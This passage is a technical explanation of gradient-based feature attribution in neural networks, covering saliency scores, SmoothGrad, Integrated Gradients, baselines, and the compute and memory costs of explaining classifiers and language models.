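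A language model chooses each token (a word or word piece) from tens of thousands of options, so an explanation of a single logit combines many separate decisions. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give the example of "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". An ordinary explanation mostly highlights "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". Comparing "barking" with "crying" highlights "dog", and comparing it with "walking" highlights "stop".

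The plain logit is still a reasonable choice for measuring how the evidence for one class would change, regardless of the others. An explanation should state which output it uses. Wang and Wang note that classifiers written in PyTorch usually leave out the softmax, so standard tools explain the logit even when the method was designed for probabilities.

### Four scores from one gradient

At $(2, 1)$, the example network outputs 3 and has gradient $(3, -3)$. The table shows four ways to turn this gradient into a score for each feature.

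| Score | Formula | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed derivative | $\partial S/\partial x_i$ | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Absolute value | $\lvert \partial S/\partial x_i \rvert$ | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Square | $(\partial S/\partial x_i)^2$ | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Gradient times input | $x_i\,\partial S/\partial x_i$ | 6 | −3 | 3 |

Of these scores, only the signed derivative always shows whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. For a loan applicant, that may be the most useful part of the explanation. The sign is harder to interpret in photographs. Brightening a dog's fur may help the classifier recognize the dog against a dark background but hinder it against a light one, so maps often show absolute values.

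Squares rank the features in the same order as absolute values but exaggerate the differences. Derivatives of 3 and 1 account for 75% and 25% of the total as absolute values, and for 90% and 10% as squares. The advantage of squares is that they add up to the squared length of the gradient:

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 = \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2$$

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) define sensitivity analysis by this formula in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. They stress that the squares divide up the function's local variation, not its value.

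Gradient times input comes closer to dividing up the output value itself. Shrikumar and colleagues explain that it is a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the feature were zero. In the worked network, the estimate for $x_2$ is −3, which is exact, because setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output from 3 to 6. The estimate for $x_1$ is 6, but setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by only 3, because the first hidden unit switches off when $x_1$ falls to 1 and lowering $x_1$ further has no effect.

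The two products add up to the output because the network equals $3x_1 - 3x_2$ near $(2, 1)$, with no constant term. Its only bias is the −4 in the second hidden unit, which is off. At $(3, 2)$ both units are on, and the network equals

$$S = 5.5x_1 + 7x_2 - 20$$

The products are now 16.5 and 14, which add up to 30.5, while the output is 10.5. The difference of −20 is the bias of −4 multiplied by the output weight of 5.

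Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give the general rule for ReLU networks, where $b$ is the list of all biases:

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x) \cdot x + \nabla_b f(x) \cdot b$$

Without biases, doubling the input doubles every activation and the output, so the first term alone equals the output. The second term can be large in a network with biases, and it includes the fixed averages that batch normalisation subtracts. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these averages were often much larger than the ordinary biases. They also proved that, in general, one score per feature can't both account for the full output and depend only on the linear function that applies near the input. For example, a linear model with two features has two weights and a constant, and two scores can't represent all three.

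Gradient times input always gives a feature with the value zero a score of zero, however sensitive the output is to that feature. If black pixels have the value 0, a dog's black nose gets a score of zero even if the network relies on it. Many programs subtract the average colour from each image before classifying it, and then pixels of the average colour get a score of zero instead.

### From numbers to pixels and words

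The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest magnitude among a pixel's three colour-channel derivatives, so 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 become 0.05. Adding the squares instead gives 0.003, and these scores add up over all pixels to the squared length of the gradient. Adding the signed derivatives gives −0.02, the rate at which the logit changes as all three channels increase equally. But derivatives of 0.05 and −0.05 would cancel, even though a change of colour would affect the logit.

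Montavon and colleagues suggest adding the three scores when the scores divide up the output. With gradient times input in a network without biases, the resulting pixel scores also add up to the output.

For text, the derivatives have to be grouped to give each word one score, because a network represents each word or token by a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient has one derivative for each number. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, used embeddings of 300 numbers in a network that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. They scored each word by the sum of its 300 squared derivatives, which is the squared norm of its gradient. Yin and Neubig summed the absolute values instead, and *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) used both that sum and the norm, which is the square root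 of the sum of squares.

All these scores are positive or zero, so they can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. In a post about space, Arras and colleagues found that the norm gave the word "ride" some weight for topics other than motorcycles, while a method with signed scores marked it as strong evidence against those topics. Yin and Neubig left norms out of a user study partly because norms don't show direction.

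The dot product of the embedding $e_t$ and its gradient keeps the sign:

$$R_t = e_t \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial e_t}$$

Gradient times input, summed over the numbers in a word's embedding, is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. Suppose two words both have the gradient $(3, -1)$, and their embeddings are $(1, 2)$ and $(-2, 1)$. The squared norm of the gradient is 10 for both words, but the dot products are 1 and −7, so the first word slightly supports the class and the second counts strongly against it.

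Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, point out another way to interpret the dot product. A word can be represented by a list with one entry per vocabulary word, set to 1 for that word and 0 for all others. The dot product is the derivative of the output with respect to the entry that is 1. It estimates the effect of replacing the word's embedding with zeros, a vector that may not correspond to any real word. The norm measures the output's sensitivity to small shifts of the embedding, which usually don't produce a real word's embedding either.

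### Metres and millimetres

Every derivative is a rate per unit of its feature. Suppose a model predicts a health score from a person's height and weight, with a derivative of 5 per metre and 0.2 per kilogram. Height seems to matter more. If the same model takes height in millimetres, the derivative becomes

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{\text{mm}}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{\text{m}}} \cdot \frac{1}{1000} = 0.005$$

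and weight now ranks first, although every prediction is the same. With squared derivatives, the change of units makes a difference of a factor of a million.

One remedy is to standardise each feature before training by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each derivative then measures the effect of a change of one standard deviation. For a model trained on raw values, multiplying each derivative by the feature's standard deviation gives the same scores. If heights have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and weights one of 15 kilograms, the scores are 0.5 for height and 3 for weight, whether height is in metres or millimetres.

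Gradient times input doesn't depend on the size of the unit. For a person 1.8 metres tall, the score for height is $5 \times 1.8 = 9$ in metres and $0.005 \times 1800 = 9$ in millimetres. But the score depends on where the scale puts zero. A temperature of 20 °C is about 293 kelvin, and one degree is the same size on both scales. If the derivative is 0.1 per degree, the score is 2 in Celsius and about 29.3 in kelvin. Standardising a feature also moves its zero point to the mean, so a person of average height would get a score of zero.

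The units of an embedding are arbitrary too. Doubling the number at one position in every embedding and halving the weights that multiply it would leave the predictions unchanged but halve the derivatives for that number. This could change how words rank by the norm of their gradients, but not by the dot product of gradient and embedding.

A standard deviation isn't always the most useful step. It describes how much people in the data differ, but a refused loan applicant may care more about changes they could realistically make. An analyst could instead multiply the derivative for monthly income by €100 and the derivative for debt by €1,000. The steps have to be small enough for the linear estimate to hold, which the analyst can check with one more forward pass per feature.

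## Averaging several gradients, and how that multiplies the cost

A gradient describes how the output responds at one exact input. In deep networks it can change abruptly between inputs that look identical, which makes the scores noisy. It can also be zero for a feature that helped to produce the output, because the output has stopped responding to that feature. The usual remedy for both problems is to average the gradients at many inputs. Computing one gradient takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so averaging fifty takes about as much as a hundred.

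### Why gradients are noisy

The example network of the last two sections is enough to show the cause. Its output is

$$S = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x_1 + 2x_2 - 4)$$

At the kink at $(2, 1.5)$, the derivative for $x_2$ jumps from −3 to 7 because the second hidden unit switches on. A large image classifier has many such units, and a tiny change to a photograph can switch some of them on or off.

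In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the problem grows with depth. They built networks with one input, 200 ReLU units per hidden layer and random weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input was almost no help in predicting the gradient at the next.

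A gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path contributes only if all its units are active. In the theoretical model of Balduzzi and colleagues, each input activates half of the units in a layer, and half of those are also active for another typical input. The share of common paths therefore halves with every layer, and the correlation between the two inputs' gradients is $1/2^L$ for $L$ layers, or about 0.001 for ten.

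The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, which add each block's input to its output. With batch normalisation it falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, and for one common way of scaling the blocks, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 even with 100 layers.

These results concern untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the problem, but training doesn't remove it. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) added imperceptible noise to a photograph, and a trained classifier's derivatives for a single pixel still fluctuated sharply.

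### Averaging over nearby inputs

Baehrens and colleagues had already proposed averaging gradients in 2010 to protect against outliers. One unusual training example can distort the model nearby, changing its slope more than its prediction. They suggested averaging all gradients in a hypercube centred on the point being explained, a box that extends equally far along every feature. They left the size of the box to the user.

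Nobody can compute all the gradients in such a box, and even a grid with only two values per feature doubles in size with every added feature. SmoothGrad avoids the grid by sampling at random. It adds Gaussian noise to the input $n$ times and averages the gradients:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a noise level $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. Both settings are still common. For example, *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses 50 samples and noise of 10% or 15% when it compares SmoothGrad with other methods.

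The random error of an average falls with the square root of the number of samples. If the derivative for a feature has a standard deviation of $s$ across the noisy copies, the standard error of its mean is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

At $(2, 1.5)$ in the example network, a little noise leaves the second hidden unit on in about half of the copies. The derivative for $x_2$ is then −3 or 7 with equal probability, so its true average is 2 and its standard deviation is 5. The standard error is 0.71 with 50 samples and 0.35 with 200. Halving the error takes four times as much computation, which helps explain why the maps hardly change after the first 50 samples. The formula for the standard error doesn't include the number of features, so a photograph needs no more samples than a loan application whose derivatives fluctuate as much.

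The result also depends on whether one takes absolute values before or after averaging. Averaging first gives $x_2$ a score of 2, while taking absolute values first gives the average of 3 and 7, which is 5. If a derivative jumps between −4 and 4, the noise cancels to give a signed average close to 0, but the average of the absolute values stays at 4 however many samples one takes.

### Does the average still explain the network?

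Smoothing changes what the scores describe. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the signed average is the exact gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over the same noise. The version with absolute values isn't the gradient of any smoothed model. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) also describes SmoothGrad as explaining a smooth substitute for the network.

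In the example, no point near $(2, 1.5)$ has a derivative of 2 for $x_2$. Someone who reads the score and lowers $x_2$ slightly will expect the output to fall, but it rises.

Still, few people need to know the effect of an infinitely small change. Between $x_2 = 1.4$ and $x_2 = 1.6$ the output rises from 1.8 to 2.2, which is exactly 2 per unit. The average describes the effect of a noticeable change better than the slope on either side of the kink does. The plain gradient measures sensitivity at a single point, while the smoothed gradient measures it over a neighbourhood whose size is set by $\sigma$.

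This reply works only if the noise level is meaningful, and a fixed percentage may not always be. According to *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), the explanation can change drastically with the noise level. Some noisy copies are also impossible as images, because half of the noisy versions of a black pixel are darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) found that as much as 12.6% of the noise could fall outside the valid range, and argues that this adds more noise to the maps.

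It is also unclear whether the original noise is a fault. Smilkov and colleagues considered that the scattered, seemingly random pixels may really matter to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide this. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls the question uncertain. An explanation that uses SmoothGrad should therefore state its noise level. The plain gradient is also worth looking at, and takes only two more forward passes.

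### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Averaging over a small neighbourhood can't help if the output is flat throughout it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the feature is saturated, so the gradient is 0. This correctly shows that a small change to $x$ would have no effect, but setting $x$, the only feature, to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

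Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies each feature's average by the feature's total change:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

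A program replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps. To explain $f$ at $x = 2$ from a baseline of 0 with four steps, it can compute the gradient at the middle of each step, at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. The gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying by the change of 2 in $x$ gives an attribution of 1, exactly how much the output rose.

With the exact integral, the attributions of all features always add up to the difference between the two outputs:

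$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property is called completeness. By the chain rule, as the input moves along the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of each feature's derivative times that feature's total change. Adding up these rates over the whole line gives the total change in the output.

Integrated Gradients divides the change in output from the baseline among the features, so it measures something different from sensitivity analysis. A gradient of zero may be more useful than an Integrated Gradients score to a refused loan applicant who wants to know what to change next.

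### What the baseline changes

The attributions depend on the baseline. In the one-feature example, a baseline of 1 gives an attribution of 0, because the output there is already 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero that contains no signal. For text they use embeddings of all zeros. These conditions don't settle the choice. The example network has an output of 3 at $(2, 1)$ and an output of 0 at both $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. On the way from either baseline the gradient is $(3, -3)$, but the features change by different amounts:

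| Baseline | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 3 | 0 | 3 |

From the first baseline, $x_2$ counts against the output. From the second it has no effect, because it doesn't change. Both explanations are complete.

For the same reason, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, just as gradient times input does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, add that zero often has a meaning of its own in tabular data. Alternatives include blurred images and random pixels, each with its own drawbacks. Expected gradients instead averages the attributions over many baselines, such as inputs drawn from the training data.

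### Counting the passes

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum to within 5% of the integral. A translation system needed 100 to 1,000 because its output was far from linear along the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses 200 steps for image classifiers. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested 100 to 1,500 steps on language models and chose 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral and 1,000 for Qwen.

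Integrated Gradients can produce noisy maps too, because the gradients along the path fluctuate. Smilkov and colleagues therefore combined the two methods by running Integrated Gradients on every noisy copy and averaging the results. The number of gradients to compute is the number of copies times the number of steps.

| Computation | Gradients | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 1 | about 2 |
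| SmoothGrad, 50 samples | 50 | about 100 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 | about 100 |
| Integrated Gradients, 300 steps | 300 | about 600 |
| Integrated Gradients with 50 steps on 50 noisy copies | 2,500 | about 5,000 |

At 0.01 seconds per forward pass, fifty gradients take a second and the combination takes 50 seconds.

Averaging about a hundred gradients is no faster than the simplest perturbation methods, since covering a photograph with 196 grey patches, one at a time, takes 197 forward passes. But averaging still gives a score for every pixel. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, even combining both averaging methods takes only about a thirtieth of the computation that finite differences need.

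### When to stop

Completeness makes it possible to test Integrated Gradients by comparing the sum of the attributions with $F(x) - F(x')$, which takes at most two extra forward passes. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the two equals the numerical error of the integral, summed over the features.

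The earlier calculation with four steps had no gap because the kink at $x = 1$ happened to fall between two steps. With three steps, the midpoints are 1/3, 1 and 5/3. With the usual slope of 0 at the kink, the gradients are 1, 0 and 0, so the attribution is 0.67 and the gap is 0.33. The attribution also depends on where in each step the gradient is taken. Sundararajan and colleagues' formula uses the end of each step, which gives only 0.5 for four steps and 0.98 for a hundred.

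A gap of zero doesn't guarantee that the individual scores are right, because errors in different features can cancel. For example, the correct attributions for $F = f(x_1) - f(x_2)$ at $(2, 2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, are 1 and −1. Three steps give 0.67 and −0.67, which still add up to 0, the change in the output.

Some variants have no gap by design, so the gap is useless as a test for them. The method in *IG-Lens* (2026), which attributes an output to a transformer's layers, credits each step with the observed change in output. These changes add up to the total for any number of steps.

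SmoothGrad has no known total to compare with, so a simple check is to run it twice with different random noise and see whether the highest-scoring features stay the same. The samples also give an estimate of $s$, and so of the standard error, without further passes.

For Integrated Gradients, the equivalent check is to raise the number of steps until the conclusion stops changing. Agreement between two settings isn't enough. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) repeated its analysis, which compares how similar sets of attributions are, with one to seven steps. The main difference was 0.10 with both two and three steps, then jumped to 0.31 with four and was 0.26 with seven. Stopping when two results agreed would have given less than half of the final value. Doubling the number of steps is a safer test than adding one.

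### Using fewer gradients

Some of the clearest measured savings come from choosing the steps more carefully. In the saturated example, every gradient beyond $x = 1$ is zero, so equal steps use half of the computation where the output doesn't change. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) puts more steps where the output changes most. It reached a completeness gap of 0.02 with 2.7 times fewer steps than the standard method, and a gap of 0.005 with 3.6 times fewer. Running time fell by almost the same factors. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, optimised the positions of the points and report up to four times less computation and scores up to 20% better on one common test of explanations.

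*XU-RS* (2026) uses more points for some baselines than for others. To explain a language model's uncertainty, it used 512 points for each of 123 baselines and 2,048 for each of the other five. The total was 73,216 gradients, or 27.9% of the 262,144 needed to use 2,048 points for every baseline. Nobody ran the full calculation, so it is unknown how much accuracy the shortcut lost. The total also leaves out earlier calculations and checks, so the real reduction was smaller.

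Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average over baselines placed at random along the path. They prove that a single weighted sum gives the same result as the random sampling. For smooth functions, the sum's error falls in proportion to $1/m$, compared with $1/\sqrt{m}$ for sampling. The sum therefore takes less computation than sampling, but it needs as many gradients as ordinary Integrated Gradients with the same number of steps.

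They also report that the variance caused by noisy gradients falls to a third, which they confirmed on three simple functions of three variables, not on neural networks. This doesn't necessarily improve the explanation. With evenly distributed baselines, the weight of each gradient grows from 0 at the original baseline to 1 at the input. If the gradient is constant, as in their linear test function, this halves the score but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only to 58%, so the noise is slightly larger relative to the score than before. The attributions also no longer satisfy ordinary completeness, and part of the saturation problem returns. For $f$ at $x = 2$, the attribution is 0.25 instead of 1, because the nonzero gradients all lie in the half of the path with the lowest weights.

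Random sampling reduces computation more when two averages would otherwise multiply the number of gradients. Expected gradients with 50 baselines and 50 steps each would take 2,500 gradients. Drawing each baseline together with a single random point on its path reduces this to 50 gradients, or about as much computation as 100 forward passes. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) notes that this estimate is correct on average and performs well in the standard method. The same approach works for SmoothGrad combined with Integrated Gradients, provided that one averages signed scores. The estimate is noisier than one from all 2,500 gradients, but one can add samples until it is stable.

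*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) avoids sampling by softening each unit's on-off decision with a formula, although this again explains a modified network. Sometimes the task also needs less precision than the default settings provide. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) tested how many steps Integrated Gradients needed to detect texts that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier. Going from 10 to 100 steps raised the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.803 to 0.839, and the time per text from 0.043 to 0.296 seconds. The method's ability to pick out the altered words hardly improved after 25 steps. Since the time grows linearly with the number of steps, 25 steps would take about 0.085 seconds per text, less than a third of the time for 100.

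## Explaining many outputs, many records and long texts

Averaging multiplies the number of gradients behind one explanation, and a project may need many explanations. If it covers $N$ records, averages $A$ gradients at a time and explains $K$ outputs separately, the computation in forward passes is about

$$N \times A \times (K + 1)$$

Computing the gradients of $K$ outputs for one input takes as much compute as $K + 1$ forward passes, counting each backward pass as one forward pass. All $K$ backward passes can share the activations from a single forward pass. A single gradient therefore takes the equivalent of 2 forward passes. Explaining ten outputs for each of a thousand records, with 50 gradients per average, takes the equivalent of 550,000 forward passes.

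### One backward pass for each output

The Jacobian $J$ is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, with one row per output. A backward pass starts from a single number, so each row needs its own pass.

This matters little for a photo classifier, because people rarely ask about more than one or two classes. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. For a colour photograph of 512 × 512 pixels and 21 classes, it has about 5.5 million logits. If a backward pass takes 0.01 seconds, explaining only the winning class at each pixel takes 262,144 passes, or 44 minutes. The full Jacobian takes 15 hours, and its 4.3 trillion entries fill 17 terabytes. (Forward mode would be faster here, because it takes one run per feature and there are seven times as many outputs as features.)

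Most questions about a segmentation network concern whole objects rather than single pixels. An analyst can add up the "car" logits of all the pixels that the network labelled as car, and run one backward pass from the total. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the resulting map shows which changes would raise the car logits overall. But opposite effects cancel, so a pixel scores zero if brightening it raises the logits of a hundred other pixels and lowers those of another hundred by the same amount.

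Adding up too many outputs can erase the explanation. The softmax probabilities of all classes add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero for every feature. The NeuralSens package of Pizarroso and colleagues offers an overall mean sensitivity, which averages each feature's derivatives over all the outputs. For softmax probabilities this average is always zero, so only the package's other measures are useful.

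A sum is one case of a more general rule. For any list of weights $v$, with one weight per output, a single backward pass gives the weighted combination of all the rows:

$$v^{\top} J = \nabla_x \,(v^{\top} y)$$

where $y$ is the list of outputs. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) applies this to language models. If a model's final hidden state has 4,096 numbers, its full Jacobian takes 4,096 backward passes. Choosing $v$ to represent one candidate word gives the influence of every position in the text on that word in one pass.

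Random weights make it possible to sample the outputs without cancellation. If each weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the square of the result for feature $i$ is, on average, the sum of the squared derivatives of all the outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v^{\top} J)_i^2\big] = \sum_k J_{ki}^2$$

The random weights make the products of different outputs' derivatives positive as often as negative, so these products average out. With $n$ random lists of weights, each needing one backward pass, the standard error is at most $\sqrt{2/n}$ of the true value, or 20% for 50 passes. This bound doesn't depend on the number of outputs, so it is the same for a segmentation network as for a small classifier.

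Another way to get a single number is to explain the model's error. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, used language models to predict the brain activity of people reading a story. Each prediction covers many small regions of the brain, called voxels. They differentiated the mean squared difference between predicted and recorded activity, which takes one backward pass for all the voxels together. But the resulting scores explain the error rather than the predicted activity. The gradient weights each voxel by its prediction error, so a voxel that the model predicts perfectly has no influence on the scores.

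### Many records in one pass

Adding up the outputs of different records doesn't mix their gradients, because each record has its own input features. For a batch of records $x_1, x_2, \dots$,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_n} \sum_m S(x_m) = \nabla S(x_n)$$

The output for record $m$ doesn't depend on the features of record $n$, so all but one term of the sum are zero. In the example network of the previous sections, the records $(2, 1)$ and $(3, 2)$ have outputs of 3 and 10.5. One backward pass from their sum, 13.5, gives the gradients $(3, -3)$ for the first record and $(5.5, 7)$ for the second, as two separate passes would.

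Batching saves time, although the amount of arithmetic stays the same. A graphics card works on many records in parallel, so a batch of 100 usually takes far less than 100 times as long as one record, but it needs about 100 times as much memory for activations. The program should add the outputs rather than average them, because averaging divides every gradient by the batch size.

The method fails when records affect one another's outputs. Suppose a layer subtracts the batch average from each value, as batch normalisation does in training mode. The results always add up to zero, so a backward pass from their sum gives a gradient of zero for every record. Evaluation mode solves this problem for batch normalisation, but it doesn't help with a model that scores each account in a social network partly by its neighbours' features. The batch gradient for one account then also includes its effect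 on its neighbours' scores, so the analyst has to explain each account separately.

A batch can also hold several copies of the same record, with a different output selected in each. This computes several rows of the Jacobian at once, though the amount of arithmetic still grows with each row. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models, scores every token of a multiple-choice question separately for each answer option. It describes gradient times input as taking a single forward and backward pass per sample. With four options, that can only be true if all four are processed in one batch, which takes as much arithmetic as four passes because each option is a different continuation of the question.

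### Importance over a whole data set

Computing a gradient for each record takes time proportional to the number of records. Small networks are so fast that this hardly matters. Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, trained a network with 64 hidden units to predict credit card defaults from 23 features. They scored each feature by the root of its mean squared derivative:

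$$r_j = \sqrt{\frac{g_{1j}^2 + g_{2j}^2 + \dots + g_{Nj}^2}{N}}$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the derivative for feature $j$ in record $i$. They then rescaled the scores to add up to 100. For 25,000 records this took 0.5 seconds, while LIME took 6 hours. At the same rate, a million records would take 20 seconds.

The two methods agreed on four of the five most important features. LIME produces only local explanations, so Horel and colleagues ranked features by how often it selected them. The comparison shows how poorly LIME suits this task, since it has to fit a new linear model for each of the 25,000 records. It is no guide to which ranking is right. For that, Horel and colleagues generated data from a known formula:

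$$Y = \cos X_1 + \sin X_2 + 2X_3 + X_4 + 0.01X_5 + \text{noise}$$

The trained network's score for $X_3$ was twice that for $X_4$, the scores for $X_1$ and $X_2$ were about equal, and the score for $X_5$ was almost zero. This is close to what the formula implies. With normally distributed inputs, the exact scores for $X_1$ through $X_5$ are about 15, 17, 45, 23 and 0.2.

NeuralSens reports the mean, standard deviation and root mean square of each feature's derivatives. The square of the root mean square equals the sum of the squares of the other two. For $f = x_2^2$, with $x_2$ spread evenly around zero, the derivative $2x_2$ has a mean of zero and a large standard deviation. A reader who saw only the mean might conclude that $x_2$ has no effect.

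*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques Based on Partial Derivatives* (Pizarroso Gonzalo, 2023), the thesis of the package's lead author, states that a feature is irrelevant if the mean and standard deviation of its derivative are both near zero, and that a standard deviation far from zero indicates a nonlinear relationship. However, a large standard deviation can also come from an interaction between features. In $f = x_1 x_2$, for example, the output is a straight-line function of $x_1$ for any fixed $x_2$, but the derivative for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which varies from record to record.

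To reveal features that matter only in a few records, *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* plots a whole family of averages, the α-curve:

$$M_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x^i)\right|^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $M_\alpha$ is the mean absolute derivative, with $\alpha = 2$ it is the root mean square, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the maximum. In the earlier example, one feature has a derivative of 10 in one record out of a thousand and zero elsewhere, and the other has a derivative of 1 throughout. The second feature has $M_\alpha = 1$ for every $\alpha$. For the first, $M_\alpha$ rises from 0.01 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.32 at 2 and 1 at 3, and approaches 10 as $\alpha$ grows. The curve of $M_\alpha$ against $\alpha$ therefore shows the rare effect that a single average would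 have hidden, and it can be computed from the gradients already obtained.

In his thesis, Pizarroso Gonzalo timed this kind of analysis against other methods on a laptop. He used networks with one hidden layer that predict a song's release year from its sound, and varied the number of records from 1,000 to 10,000. The methods of Garson and Olden were fastest, since they use only the weights. Computing derivatives took about as long as Lek's profile method, which varies one feature at a time while holding the others at fixed values. Partial dependence plots, which average the effect of such changes over the data, took longer. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by comparing many subsets of them, was slowest, and its time grew fastest with the number of records. When he added features but kept the number of records fixed, the time for derivatives stayed roughly constant, while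 Lek's method slowed considerably.

He also compared his package's layer-by-layer formulas with the automatic differentiation in PyTorch, a common machine learning library. The formulas were faster, most clearly for second and third derivatives, which take much more computation. With 35 features, there are 35 first derivatives per output and record, but 42,875 third derivatives. An analyst who needs only a gradient would gain much less from the special formulas.

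For large networks, the simplest remedy is to sample the records. At 0.02 seconds per gradient, a million photographs take five and a half hours, while a random sample of 10,000 takes 200 seconds. The standard error depends on the sample size, not the size of the full data set. With 10,000 photographs, it is one hundredth of the derivative's standard deviation, which is usually small enough to rank features. But if a feature matters in only ten of the million photographs, the sample has a 90% chance of missing all ten.

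### Memory

A network that only makes a prediction can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs many of them again to compute the derivatives of activation functions and of the products in attention, so the memory for activations grows with the number of layers. With large models, memory can run out long before computing time becomes a problem.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, describe a remedy now known as checkpointing. The program divides a network of $n$ layers into $k$ segments and stores only the activations at the boundaries. On the way back, it reruns one segment at a time from the nearest boundary to recover the rest. The memory it needs is proportional to

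$$k + \frac{n}{k}$$

which is smallest when $k = \sqrt{n}$. A network of 100 layers then needs memory for about 20 layers' activations instead of 100. For a residual network with 1,000 layers, Chen and colleagues reduced the memory from 48 GB to 7 GB.

Recovering the activations takes about one extra forward pass. This increases the computation for a training step by a third, from about three forward passes to four, and for an explanation by half, from about two to three.

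Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, is a useful example. It has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers. For a text of 4,500 tokens, one such set of numbers takes up 37 MB at two bytes each. Every layer also computes many other values, above all in its feed-forward block, which is 14,336 units wide. If the weights are frozen, a backward pass needs roughly 61,000 numbers per token from each layer, which gives these approximate totals:

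| | Memory for activations |
|---|---|
| Prediction, one layer at a time | 0.6 GB |
| Gradient, all activations stored | 18 GB |
| Gradient, with a checkpoint at every layer | 1.7 GB |

The weights take up another 16 GB in each case. Without checkpointing, the total of 34 GB is too much for a 24 GB graphics card, but with checkpointing the explanation fits.

Two software settings can greatly increase the memory needed. If the program also computes weight gradients, it needs about 16 GB to hold them. If it stores the full table of attention weights, which has an entry for every pair of tokens in each of 32 attention heads per layer, it needs another 41 GB for this text. The table grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the memory it needs. Newer attention software avoids storing the full table by recomputing it in small blocks.

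### A budget for a language model

Suppose that a model with 8 billion parameters has read a prompt of 4,000 tokens and written an answer of 500. In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Running the model once over the whole text therefore takes

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 4{,}500 \approx 7 \times 10^{13}$$

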